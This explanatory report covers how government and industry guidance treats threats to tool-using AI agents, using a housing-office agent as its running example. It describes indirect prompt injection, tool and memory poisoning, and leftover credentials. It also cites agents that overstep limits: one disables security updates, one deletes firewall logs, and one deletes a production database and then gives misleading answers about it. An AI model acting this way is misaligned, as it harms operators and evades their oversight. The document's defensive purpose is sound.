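# Threat models for AI agents in government guidance: prompt injection, context overflow, tool poisoning, memory pollution and decommissioning

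## What a tool-using agent is and which governments have issued guidance

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, with little or no human intervention. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as one that runs a search, updates a database or sends an email. Organisations already use agents in critical infrastructure, defence and ordinary offices, and since October 2025 several national cyber security agencies have published advice on running them safely. A recurring recommendation is to start by writing a threat model, which describes what could go wrong in the system, how it could happen, what effect it would have and what the organisation does about it.

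Two documents deal with agents most directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries involved make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) issued *Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

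### The parts of an agent

Juhan Lepassaar, who heads the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, described agents in ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief* as programs that use language models "in a loop to plan, analyze and adjust their actions" until they reach an objective. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot, which stops after producing a reply. In an agent, the model produces a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step.

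An agent consists of a model, the operator's instructions, tools, outside sources of data, and usually a memory that it keeps between sessions. The software that connects these parts is called a harness. The Australian centre has released newer guidance on harnesses, which it announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

A housing office might use an agent to answer routine emails. A resident emails to ask how far her application has got and gives her case number. Her email is the trigger. The harness assembles a text for the model: the office's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from memory that look relevant, and the email. The model cannot open the case database. It can only produce a short structured text that names the lookup tool and the case number. The harness identifies this as a tool call and passes it to the database with a credential.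 The database checks the credential and returns the record. The harness then adds the record to the text and runs the model again, and the model produces a call to the email tool containing a reply. The harness sends the reply and perhaps writes a line to memory, such as a note that this resident prefers to be contacted by phone.

A programmer can connect each tool to the harness by hand, but many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by servers. Each server supplies a list of its tools with plain-language descriptions, which the model uses to choose among them. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of what the model reads.

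### Accounts, access tokens and least privilege

The credential in the housing example belongs to a service account, an account for software rather than a person, with its own permissions. To use the account, the agent presents a key or an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use a service until the pass expires or someone revokes it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that static keys and simple access tokens do not prove identity, so anyone who obtains one can use it. Organisations often leave them readable in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived credentials with a narrow scope.

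They also describe a common shortcut, where an employee lends the agent their own login. The log then shows that the employee opened a record, and nobody can tell whether the employee or the agent did it. ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, keep a register of those identities, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it.

An account's permissions are separate from its ownership. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The housing agent needs to read one case at a time and reply to the address on file, but it doesn't need to change records or search the whole database. The Five Eyes agencies give two everyday examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that serves one user but can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any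 inbox.

Organisations often break the rule of least privilege for human staff, but breaking it for agents is more damaging. Fisher and Galluzzo note that an agent with a broad instruction may try many routes to its goal, faster than any employee could, and may delete an entire dataset on the way. Even an agent with tight permissions may find an orphaned credential, a working key or account whose agent or owner is gone, and use it to gain more access. A security review therefore has to cover the agent's own account and any orphaned credentials in the systems it can reach.

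The same expectation appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An executive order of 29 September 2026 has US federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as NIST records in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An "SI agent" in these papers is an agent in the sense used here.

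### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text unrelated to access tokens, and computes what is likely to come next. Its context window is the limited number of tokens it can take into account at one time. In the housing example, the office's instructions, the tool descriptions, the notes from memory, the resident's email and the case record all reached the model as tokens in the same window, one after another.

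Developers try to keep instructions separate from other text by marking where each part begins and training models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. ASD's ACSC recommends a clear instruction hierarchy of this kind. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail. In a well-built database query, the programmer sends the command and the user's entry through separate channels, and the database never executes the entry. A language model has no such separate channel, so a sentence in an email can work as an instruction if it is written like one.

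Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a document. Every source of text that an operator connects to the agent is another place where an attacker can put such instructions.

The damage from a chatbot is usually a bad answer, which a person may notice and ignore, but an agent's bad output is a tool call that the harness may carry out before anyone checks it. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate this with an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

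That scenario is hypothetical, but it shows two separate failures. The model accepted an order it should have refused, and the account had the permissions to carry it out. An administrator can reliably fix only the account's permissions. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone gets a trusted program to use wide permissions that the person lacks.

Asking a person to approve each action helps less than one might expect. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Approval seems to work best for the few actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and somebody has to decide beforehand which actions those are.

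### What a threat model contains and who uses it

A threat model for the housing agent would start by describing the system's parts, its accounts, the data it can reach, and everyone who can get text to the model. CSA recommends mapping the agent's workflow for this purpose, to find the points an attacker could exploit. The threat model would then list the threats. One entry might describe a stranger emailing instructions that cause the model to look up another resident's case and send the stranger the record, disclosing personal data. The control would be a lookup tool that returns only cases linked to the sender's verified address. The entry would also state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the control in place (here, that a stranger has taken over the resident's mailbox), and name the person who accepts it.

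Developers use a threat model to decide what to build, and administrators use it to set permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners want testers to base their scenarios on it. The manager who approves the agent and whoever responds when something breaks also need it. A threat model is incomplete unless it names the people responsible for the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the British centre asks organisations to settle before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

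Some entries in a threat model will involve no attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they force a restart. Lepassaar attributes such behaviour to people, who gave the agent loose instructions and too much freedom. NIST, NSA and CISA classify it separately as a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. The behaviour belongs in a threat model under either view, but the definition matters when choosing guidance. The three US bodies count an action that follows from prompt injection as instructed, so their ten practices do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

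### The guidance as it stands in late 2026

Besides the Five Eyes document and Singapore's addendum, three strands of work bear on agents. The UK government has a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI has developed into a standard, EN 304 223. NIST has launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) and is preparing control overlays. NIST's identity specialists propose ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026).

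| Issuer and document | Date | Readers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and five partners, *Careful adoption* | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | General advice, with a disclaimer of liability |
| CSA, addendum on agents | Draft 22 October 2025, final 17 June 2026 | Owners of AI systems | Advice, for use with CSA's 2024 guidelines |
| UK government, code of practice | January 2025 | Developers and operators of AI | Voluntary |
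| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, available by May 2026 | Developers and operators of AI | European standard, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST, agent standards initiative | 17 February 2026 | Industry and standards bodies | Programme of research and voluntary guidelines |
| NIST, control overlays | Concept paper 14 August 2025 | Users and developers of AI systems | In preparation |
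| Booth and colleagues, identity tenets | 27 October 2026 | Enterprises and consumer services | Blog post, basis for later demonstrations |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices | October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |

The Five Eyes document is the broadest of these. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal update, describes it as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents, with more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. The agencies do not rank the recommendations, so each organisation has to work out which ones its agent needs. But they are firm that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access. Read literally, that rules out the housing agent, because a case record is personal data. Yet the agencies also recommend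 human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect many readers to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

The guidance from Singapore's agency is more permissive. Its worked examples include coding assistants, automated client onboarding and fraud detection, the last two of which normally involve sensitive data. Under this guidance, system owners assess risk based on the particular agent's capabilities, then choose controls to match. It is probably the more usable of the two for an organisation that has already decided to let an agent handle personal data.

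The British code and the ETSI standard, EN 304 223, cover AI systems in general. The NCSC applied the standard to agents when it summarised the Five Eyes document, using it as the basis for a short list of measures including least privilege, temporary credentials, monitoring and a threat model of the deployment. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own rules for staff who build small agents in office software. In *AI Insights* (2026), the department asks for a manager's written approval before an agent goes live and an entry in an internal inventory that describes what the agent does.

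NIST has the most work under way but has finished the least of it for agents. It plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, with additions and explanations for one kind of system. By 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper, the project page had an outline only for predictive AI. The delay matters because US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53, so an overlay for agents would probably influence them more than any other document in the table.

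NIST's work on agent identity has progressed faster. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that ten tenets were developed from more than 600 responses to a February 2026 concept paper. Under the tenets, agents should be traceable to whoever launched them, have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and be unable to alter the log. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans to publish a practice guide after its demonstrations. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident-response guidance, with related material on autonomous agents. Until those texts appear, a US organisation can use the Five Eyes document for advice on agents and the general SP 800-53 catalogue for controls, but has to work out for itself how the controls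 relate to the advice.

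## Choosing a list of threats and placing the five risks in it

A threat model normally starts from an existing list of threats, because a team working from memory will miss some. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to use up-to-date lists made for agents and name two sources. One is the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. The Five Eyes document and Singapore's addendum also have their own categories, so an organisation has at least four schemes to choose from.

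Five risks make a useful test of these schemes. Prompt injection is the best known. Context overflow happens when an agent gets more text or work than it can hold or process, so that it loses instructions or stalls. Tool poisoning is hostile or misleading content in a tool's description, code or replies. Memory pollution is false, hostile or outdated content in the store an agent keeps between sessions. Decommissioning, or taking an agent out of service, is a risk when the agent's accounts or keys keep working afterwards. None of the four schemes has a heading for every risk, mainly because each sorts threats by a different principle.

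### What each scheme sorts by

The Five Eyes agencies sort by source of risk, meaning the weakness in the organisation's own system that lets harm happen. They have five categories:

- privilege, where the agent has more access than it needs
- design and configuration, where someone set the agent up insecurely
- behaviour, where the agent acts in ways its developers did not expect, with or without an attacker
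- structure, where trouble spreads through the links between agents, tools and outside services
- accountability, where nobody can reconstruct what caused an action

Two of the agencies' scenarios show how the sorting works. In one, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the other, an attacker compromises an outside supplier's scheduling component, which a customer support agent uses. The agent still relies on permission checks it made at start-up, so the attacker can reach account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing.

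Both attacks begin with a compromised component, but the agencies classify each case by the organisation's main mistake. They file the procurement case under privilege because the agent had excessive access, and the support case under design and configuration because the agent relied on stale permission checks. The categories are therefore good for deciding what to repair but less helpful for recognising an attack.

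CSA's addendum sorts threats by layer into classical threats that any software faces, threats that come with the language model, and threats that are new to agents. It also sorts them by capability, so the owner of an agent that only searches documents can spend less time on threats that depend on running code. The security company CrowdStrike welcomed this focus on capabilities in its consultation reply, *Request for Comment Response* (2025).

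The addendum also reproduces fifteen agent threats from OWASP: memory poisoning (T1), tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), cascading hallucination attacks (T5), intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), repudiation and untraceability (T8), identity spoofing and impersonation (T9), overwhelming the human in the loop (T10), unexpected code execution (T11), agent communication poisoning (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14) and human manipulation (T15).

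OWASP has since published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. *Agentic Security*, by the OWASP leader John Sotiropoulos (2026), gives an example for each entry.

| Code | Threat | Example from Sotiropoulos |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send a thread outside the company when the user asked only for a summary |
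| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | A crafted request leads an agent to treat valid records as old and delete them |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a less trusted agent during a handover |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool's output suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | A web page leads an agent to download and run a script |
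| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted text enters an assistant's long-term memory and distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false alert makes a chain of defence agents shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | An agent reports that it has checked a payment, and an employee approves a fraud |
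| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A coding agent deletes a production database and gives misleading answers about it |

This list includes both causes and effects, so one incident can fall under several codes. For example, ASI04 describes a way into the system, and ASI08 describes how damage spreads after something goes wrong. The names also vary between copies, so a threat model should cite the code as well as the name. Some of the slides call ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", a name from the draft, while FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, uses the published name, "Memory & Context Poisoning".

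The OWASP list draws on a wide consultation that included NIST, the British NCSC, banks and AI companies. Some of the people involved also work on the official guidance. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's AI security code, and NIST's lead on adversarial AI sits on the OWASP review board. Agreement between OWASP and the agencies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

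MITRE ATLAS sorts threats by what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage of an attack. These stages, called tactics, include gaining access, keeping it, stealing data and doing damage. Under each tactic, ATLAS lists techniques, the specific methods attackers use. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so security teams that already use ATT&CK will find ATLAS familiar. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend ATT&CK for the general security work that should come before deploying any agent. Because every entry in ATLAS describes an attacker's goal or method, it is poorly suited to classifying harm that an agent causes by accident.

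### Where the five risks fall

The table splits context overflow into two rows, because its two effects fall in different places.

| Risk | Five Eyes categories | OWASP T1 to T15, as used by CSA | OWASP Top 10 for agents | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Behaviour, with effects under structure and privilege | T6, often leading to T2 or T11 | ASI01, often leading to ASI02, ASI05 or ASI06 | LLM Prompt Injection |
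| Context overflow: exhausted resources | Structure | T4 | No heading; ASI08 if the failure spreads | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting |
| Context overflow: lost instructions | No heading; behaviour is closest | No heading | No heading | No entry for accidental loss |
| Tool poisoning | Structure | No heading; T2 covers resulting misuse | ASI04 | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Memory pollution | No heading; structure is closest | T1 if deliberate; T5 for some of the agent's own errors | ASI06 if deliberate | AI Agent Context Poisoning, if deliberate |
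| Decommissioning | No heading; privilege is closest | No heading; T3 and T9 are closest | No heading; ASI03 is closest | Valid Accounts, if an attacker uses a leftover account |

Several of these placements are judgement calls, especially where the table gives only the closest category. MITRE revises ATLAS often, so a team should check the technique names against the current version before copying them into a threat model.

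**Prompt injection** is hard to place because many categories share it as a cause. The Five Eyes agencies mention it as a weakness inherited from language models, as something a web search can bring into the agent's context, and as a form of malicious exploitation under behaviour. It also appears in their scenario for structural risk, where a malicious tool sends harmful instructions back into a system of several agents. The OWASP examples for ASI02, ASI05 and ASI06 all begin with an attacker's text reaching the model.

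The overlap between threats is clearest with memory poisoning. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes how hidden instructions in a document, email or web page can alter what an assistant remembers. An email containing such instructions is a prompt injection when the assistant reads it and memory poisoning once the assistant has saved its content. A team that records these as unrelated threats may count one filter on incoming email as two protections.

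One way to avoid this problem is to record the route and the result separately. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey, does this with a table of attack surfaces, such as prompts, tools, memory and cloud accounts. For each surface, it lists the attacker's possible goals, the conditions an attack needs, the path it takes and how long its effect lasts. It also separates goals that give an attacker more power, such as gaining permissions or lasting access, from outcomes, such as data theft or fraud. In the housing office's threat model, the stranger's email would be the route, an unauthorised lookup would be the step that gives the stranger more power, and disclosure of another resident's record would be the outcome. Each control can then be listed next to the step it blocks.

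**Context overflow** needs two entries because the remedies differ. The Five Eyes agencies treat an agent running out of computing power, memory or money as a structural problem. They describe sponge attacks, which deliberately use up a system's capacity, and recommend limits on how much an agent may consume. OWASP's 2025 list for language models has a matching entry, Unbounded Consumption, but none of the ten headings in its newer list for agents mentions exhaustion. A team that replaces the older list with the newer one could easily drop the threat.

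Lost instructions have no clear place in any of the four schemes. ASI06 covers the context window, but it concerns content that an attacker plants there, while an instruction can drop out simply because a task ran too long. The Five Eyes document covers a related problem under accountability, where the agencies observe that differences in the context window can make an agent act differently on identical prompts, so its actions are hard to reproduce. Their monitoring advice is more useful here. They recommend comparing the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, which could reveal a missing instruction whatever caused the loss.

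**Tool poisoning** differs from tool misuse, in which a misled agent uses a sound tool for a harmful purpose. The OWASP Top 10 lists tool poisoning under ASI04 and tool misuse under ASI02. In Sotiropoulos's example of misuse, a tool accepts plain-language commands to clean up old items. The tool works as designed, but an attacker's request causes the agent to treat valid records as old. In the ASI04 example, an attacker gets a code repository tool to return output that looks like instructions for the next step, and the agent follows them using its own credentials.

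The distinction between poisoning and misuse affects the remedy. Replacing a bad tool, or fixing its version so that it cannot change unnoticed, helps against poisoning but not against misuse. Limiting what the agent may ask a tool to do helps against misuse and also reduces the damage from a poisoned tool. Misuse does not need an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of ASI02. The labels overlap in one case, because a hostile reply from a tool is also an indirect prompt injection, and a single entry can carry both names.

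**Memory pollution** is well covered when it is deliberate. OWASP put memory poisoning first among its fifteen threats, and ASI06 includes it. The Five Eyes document covers it less fully. The agencies count memory among the components that attackers can exploit and want operators to monitor how agents use it, but by data poisoning they mean corrupted training data. All four schemes are weak on memory that has gone out of date. If the housing agent keeps a note that a resident prefers phone calls, and she later gives up that number, the office could leave a message with a stranger. A team working through a list of attacks would probably not think of this, because nobody attacked the system.

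**Decommissioning** has no category in the Five Eyes document, although several of the agencies' recommendations would reduce the risk. They want credentials to expire when a job is complete and operators to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. They also recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running. This comparison is probably the most useful of these measures for retired agents, because it can expose an entry whose agent no longer exists. The nearest entry in the OWASP Top 10 is ASI03, which covers cached credentials and inherited roles. However, its example concerns an access token that is passed too far between working agents, so readers have to make the connection to retired agents themselves.

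Dehghantanha's survey is some help with decommissioning because it records where an attacker's foothold persists. The foothold persists in the access token for cloud services, in the stored content for memory, and in the update channel for the supply chain. Each of these can outlast the agent, so this list can serve as a first draft of what to check when an agent is retired.

### The terms official documents use

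Searching official guidance for the names of these five risks will miss relevant advice. The Five Eyes document does not use the terms "context overflow" or "memory pollution", and it does not name decommissioning as a threat. The first two terms also appear to be rare or absent in other governments' guidance.

Resource exhaustion is usually called denial of service, a sponge attack or resource overload. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre uses "denial of wallet" for agents that loop or keep retrying a task until they run up a large bill, and it recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending. Instructions lost from a full context window seem to have no settled official term. The closest phrase in the Five Eyes document is "goal drift", which covers any departure from approved objectives.

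The common term for threats to memory is memory poisoning. The Isle of Man centre uses it for malicious instructions or misleading data that an attacker gets an agent to store. It advises organisations to check content before storing it, keep each user's memory separate and set expiry limits. The centre presents expiry limits as a defence against attack, but they would also help with notes that are merely old. It uses "tool abuse" to mean unsafe use of tools, which is closer to tool misuse than to tool poisoning.

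Decommissioning usually appears under the name "end of life", in guidance on AI systems generally. *AI risk assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), sets out risk scenarios for five lifecycle stages, including end of life. NCSC-IE's guidelines for public bodies, *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), follow the same five stages. Singapore's general guidelines of 2024 also run from planning to end of life, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches comprehensive guidelines to secure AI systems*. The tables in CSA's agent addendum omit end of life, which is a good reason to read the addendum together with the general guidelines, as CSA intends.

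### Whether agents need a framework of their own

ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and they face many of the same threats as other IT. Existing frameworks also already include working processes for identity, access, monitoring and incident response. If AI security were a separate discipline, two teams could each assume that the other had secured the account an agent uses.

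The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes a similar view. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points organisations that deploy agents to established, predictable controls at the infrastructure level, and assigns continuing work on prompt injection, memory poisoning and safe tool use to the developers of the underlying models. This division of work cannot be complete, because deployers decide which mailboxes an agent reads and which tools it can call, and those decisions determine how far an injected instruction can reach.

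The argument for treating agents separately is that they can cause harm without breaking any rule that an existing framework checks. Dehghantanha argues that agents have a different kind of attack surface because they make decisions, keep information between steps and act directly through tools. Many of the dangers come from how sound parts work together. Sotiropoulos gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data. The assistant acted with the victim's own permissions, so a check on whether the user could read the files would have passed. He concludes that zero trust, the established approach of verifying every request, still matters but is not enough alone.

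CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI make a milder version of this argument in a discussion paper. They hold that AI security must extend to the features that make agents autonomous, which implies building on existing work. CrowdStrike likewise supported CSA's choice to add an agent supplement to its 2024 guidelines, a middle position that keeps a single framework.

The Five Eyes agencies accept that rules designed for human staff do not always carry over to agents, and that examining components one at a time is not enough. They also acknowledge that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS focus on weaknesses of language models, while industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms. As a result, current lists may not fully capture some attacks unique to agents, and the agencies call for shared work on better lists.

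The agencies make this admission only about OWASP's list for language models, and they include the newer OWASP Top 10 for agents only as further reading. The newer list may have closed some of the gap, since it has entries for communication between agents and for failures that spread from one agent to another, neither of which has a heading in the older list. But it has no heading for retired agents or lost instructions, so the general warning still holds.

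The two positions are compatible in practice because they mostly concern different parts of a threat model. Agent-specific lists are more useful for identifying threats, since a general framework gives no reason to suspect that a sentence in an email could cause a database lookup. For choosing controls and assigning responsibility, existing frameworks are more useful. Most of the measures Sotiropoulos lists against EchoLeak, including least privilege, monitoring and separation of duties, are familiar but need adapting to agents.

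Britain's NCSC combined the two in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. It recommended sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the NCSC also asked organisations to carry out threat modelling on prompts and tools and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. The NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace this advice.

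### Choosing a list and filling its gaps

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is probably the best starting point for an organisation buying or configuring its first agent. It is short and specific to agents, and each entry describes something a non-specialist can picture. Its main weakness is also its brevity, because anyone who treats it as complete could overlook exhausted resources, lost instructions and accounts that remain after the agent is decommissioned.

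The Five Eyes categories suit a review of permissions and responsibilities, particularly where several agents or suppliers are involved. A team that used only these categories would probably give too little attention to poisoned memory. It might also stop after finding one weakness, because the categories do not describe how an attack progresses from its entry to its final effect.

CSA's approach works well for an organisation that runs many different agents and needs to decide which threats apply to each. But if an administrator connects a new tool to a document-search agent, threats that the owner had reasonably set aside may become relevant, so the owner should review the list each time a tool is added. The list of fifteen threats also has no heading for poisoned tools, and the addendum's tables omit decommissioning.

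Testers and staff who investigate incidents will get more from ATLAS, which helps them work out what an attacker might do next. It should not be the only source for a threat model, because a team would then overlook harm that happens without an attacker, such as the agent that disables security updates to keep a server running, or the out-of-date phone number.

All four schemes can miss dangers that arise only from a combination of parts. The Five Eyes agencies recommend looking for these dangers with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, and its extension for security. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses the organisation wants to prevent and asks under what conditions each action by the system could lead to one. For the housing agent, sending a case record is safe only when the recipient is the applicant. The analyst can require a check on the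 recipient without first knowing whether an injected instruction, a poisoned tool or an old note in memory would cause the mistake. STPA takes more effort than working through a list, so it makes most sense for actions where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

A small organisation such as the housing office could use a simpler method. It could take the ten OWASP entries, remove communication between agents because it has only one, and add four rows: the agent runs out of money or capacity, it loses an instruction during a long task, it acts on an outdated note, and its service account still works after the office has stopped using the agent. The office would then assign each row to a named person, using the security procedures it already has for staff accounts and other software.

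## Mapping the agent, tracing untrusted data and scoring the risks

A list of threats does not show where in a particular agent each threat could arise. For that, the owner needs a map of the agent's workflow, which CSA makes part of a four-step procedure:

1. Assess the risks. The owner lists what the agent can do, maps the route from each input to each action, and marks where an attacker could interfere.
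2. Prioritise. The owner ranks the risks by likelihood and impact and decides which to deal with first.
3. Apply controls. Each control goes beside the step on the map that it protects.
4. Evaluate what remains. The owner scores each risk again with the control in place, then either adds more controls or has a named person accept the residual risk.

Most of the work that is new for agents is in the first step. The housing office would list what its agent can do (look up a case, send an email, save a note to memory) and every text that reaches the model. It would then draw a line from each text to each action the text could influence. Every threat on the office's list should appear on this map. If an action has no threat beside it, the office has probably overlooked something.

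### Autonomy levels

An agent is harder to map the more its model decides for itself. CSA rates this autonomy from 0 to 3, using a scale from NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*.

| Level | What happens after a request | How the housing office might use it | Controls NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One model gives one answer | A clerk pastes in an email and gets a draft reply | Ordinary security for the interface |
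| 1 | Several calls to models or tools run in a fixed order | Software looks up the case, the model drafts a reply, software sends it | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool |
| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points | The model sorts emails into status queries and complaints, each with its own fixed steps | List every path, isolate or clean untrusted data, consider human approval |
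| 3 | The model chooses which tools to call and when, revises its plan and decides when to stop | The model searches, looks up and writes until it treats the query as answered | Clean untrusted data, trace it while the agent runs, consider human approval |

Workflows at levels 1 and 2 contain no loops, so an analyst can list every path. Three decision points with two branches each give at most eight paths. At level 3, the result of each step goes back to the model, which may then call any tool or change its plan. An agent with five tools that takes ten steps could call them in 5<sup>10</sup> sequences, or almost ten million. With twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion. A document that the agent reads partway through can also lead it to take a step that the analyst did not map.

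A higher level makes an agent less predictable, but not necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA reports from its early work on securing agents that most of the risk lies in their tools. For example, a level 1 system that makes payments could do serious damage if a stranger's text reached the payment step, while a level 3 agent that can only read and answer may mislead its users but cannot move money. NVIDIA counts a tool as sensitive if it uses authority a user has delegated or changes something in the physical world. The owner should record both the agent's level and its sensitive tools, because judging the risk requires both.

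The owner can also choose a lower level. Most residents who ask about an application need one lookup and one reply. Ordinary software could do both in a fixed order at level 1, and staff could handle unusual emails. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly ask developers to define explicit control flows that limit an agent's planning.

### Tracing untrusted data through the workflow

NVIDIA points out that an attacker needs both a way to get data into the system and a harmful effect that the data can trigger. Taint tracing connects the two by marking every workflow step that untrusted data can reach.

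The housing office would begin with the sources. Incoming emails are untrusted because anyone can send one. Case records come from the office's own database, but they may contain text that an applicant typed into a form, which deserves no more trust than an email. Notes in memory are also untrusted if the agent wrote them after reading emails. The standing instructions are trusted as long as only authorised staff can change them.

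The office would then follow the untrusted text through the workflow. Once an email is in the context window, it can affect anything the model produces, including the choice of tool, the case number and the wording of the reply. NVIDIA treats all of this as untrusted, along with the output of every later step that uses it. Having a model summarise the email does not make the result safe. A decision such as whether the email is a complaint is also untrusted, because the sender can influence which branch the workflow takes even if none of their words go any further.

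Finally, the office would put a check wherever tainted data could affect a consequential action. The lookup already has one, because it returns only cases linked to the sender's verified address. When the agent replies, the harness can take the recipient's address from the case file and ignore any address the model supplies. The wording of the reply is still tainted, so the office could restrict replies to standard sentences filled in from the record, or have a person approve any reply that makes a promise.

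For workflows without loops, NVIDIA recommends first trying to rearrange or remove the risky path, then cleaning the data, and adding human approval only where neither works. Cleaning is much easier for structured data than for free text. Software can reliably reject a case number that contains anything but digits, but it has no equally reliable test for whether a paragraph of English contains an instruction.

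At level 3, untrusted data can loop back to any part of the workflow, so tracing it on paper no longer works. NVIDIA calls the general case "almost intractable" but still recommends tracing at this level, while the agent runs. The harness marks a run as tainted when untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. This suits an agent that rarely reads outside text. But every run of the housing agent starts with an outside email, so staff would have to approve every reply and would soon click "allow" without thinking.

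A finer method attaches labels to individual pieces of data instead of the whole run. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain that writing labels by hand takes a lot of work, and that software that infers which data influenced an output can be wrong. They propose requiring MCP servers to supply labels stating what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Software outside the model could then keep confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure".

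They checked the idea with Alloy, a program that searches all runs of a simplified model up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data in the model without rules but none after the rules were added, and harmless tasks such as rescheduling a meeting could still be completed. The software that would enforce the rules on a real agent was only planned, so the experiment did not measure how much labelling would cost an office or how often servers would label their data wrongly.

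Companies have also found taint tracing hard to apply from a short description. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the tracing and the workflow maps in CSA's draft addendum but asked for more guidance on the tracing. A small team will probably do best to lower the agent's autonomy to the point where the team can trace the data by hand.

### Singapore's three cases

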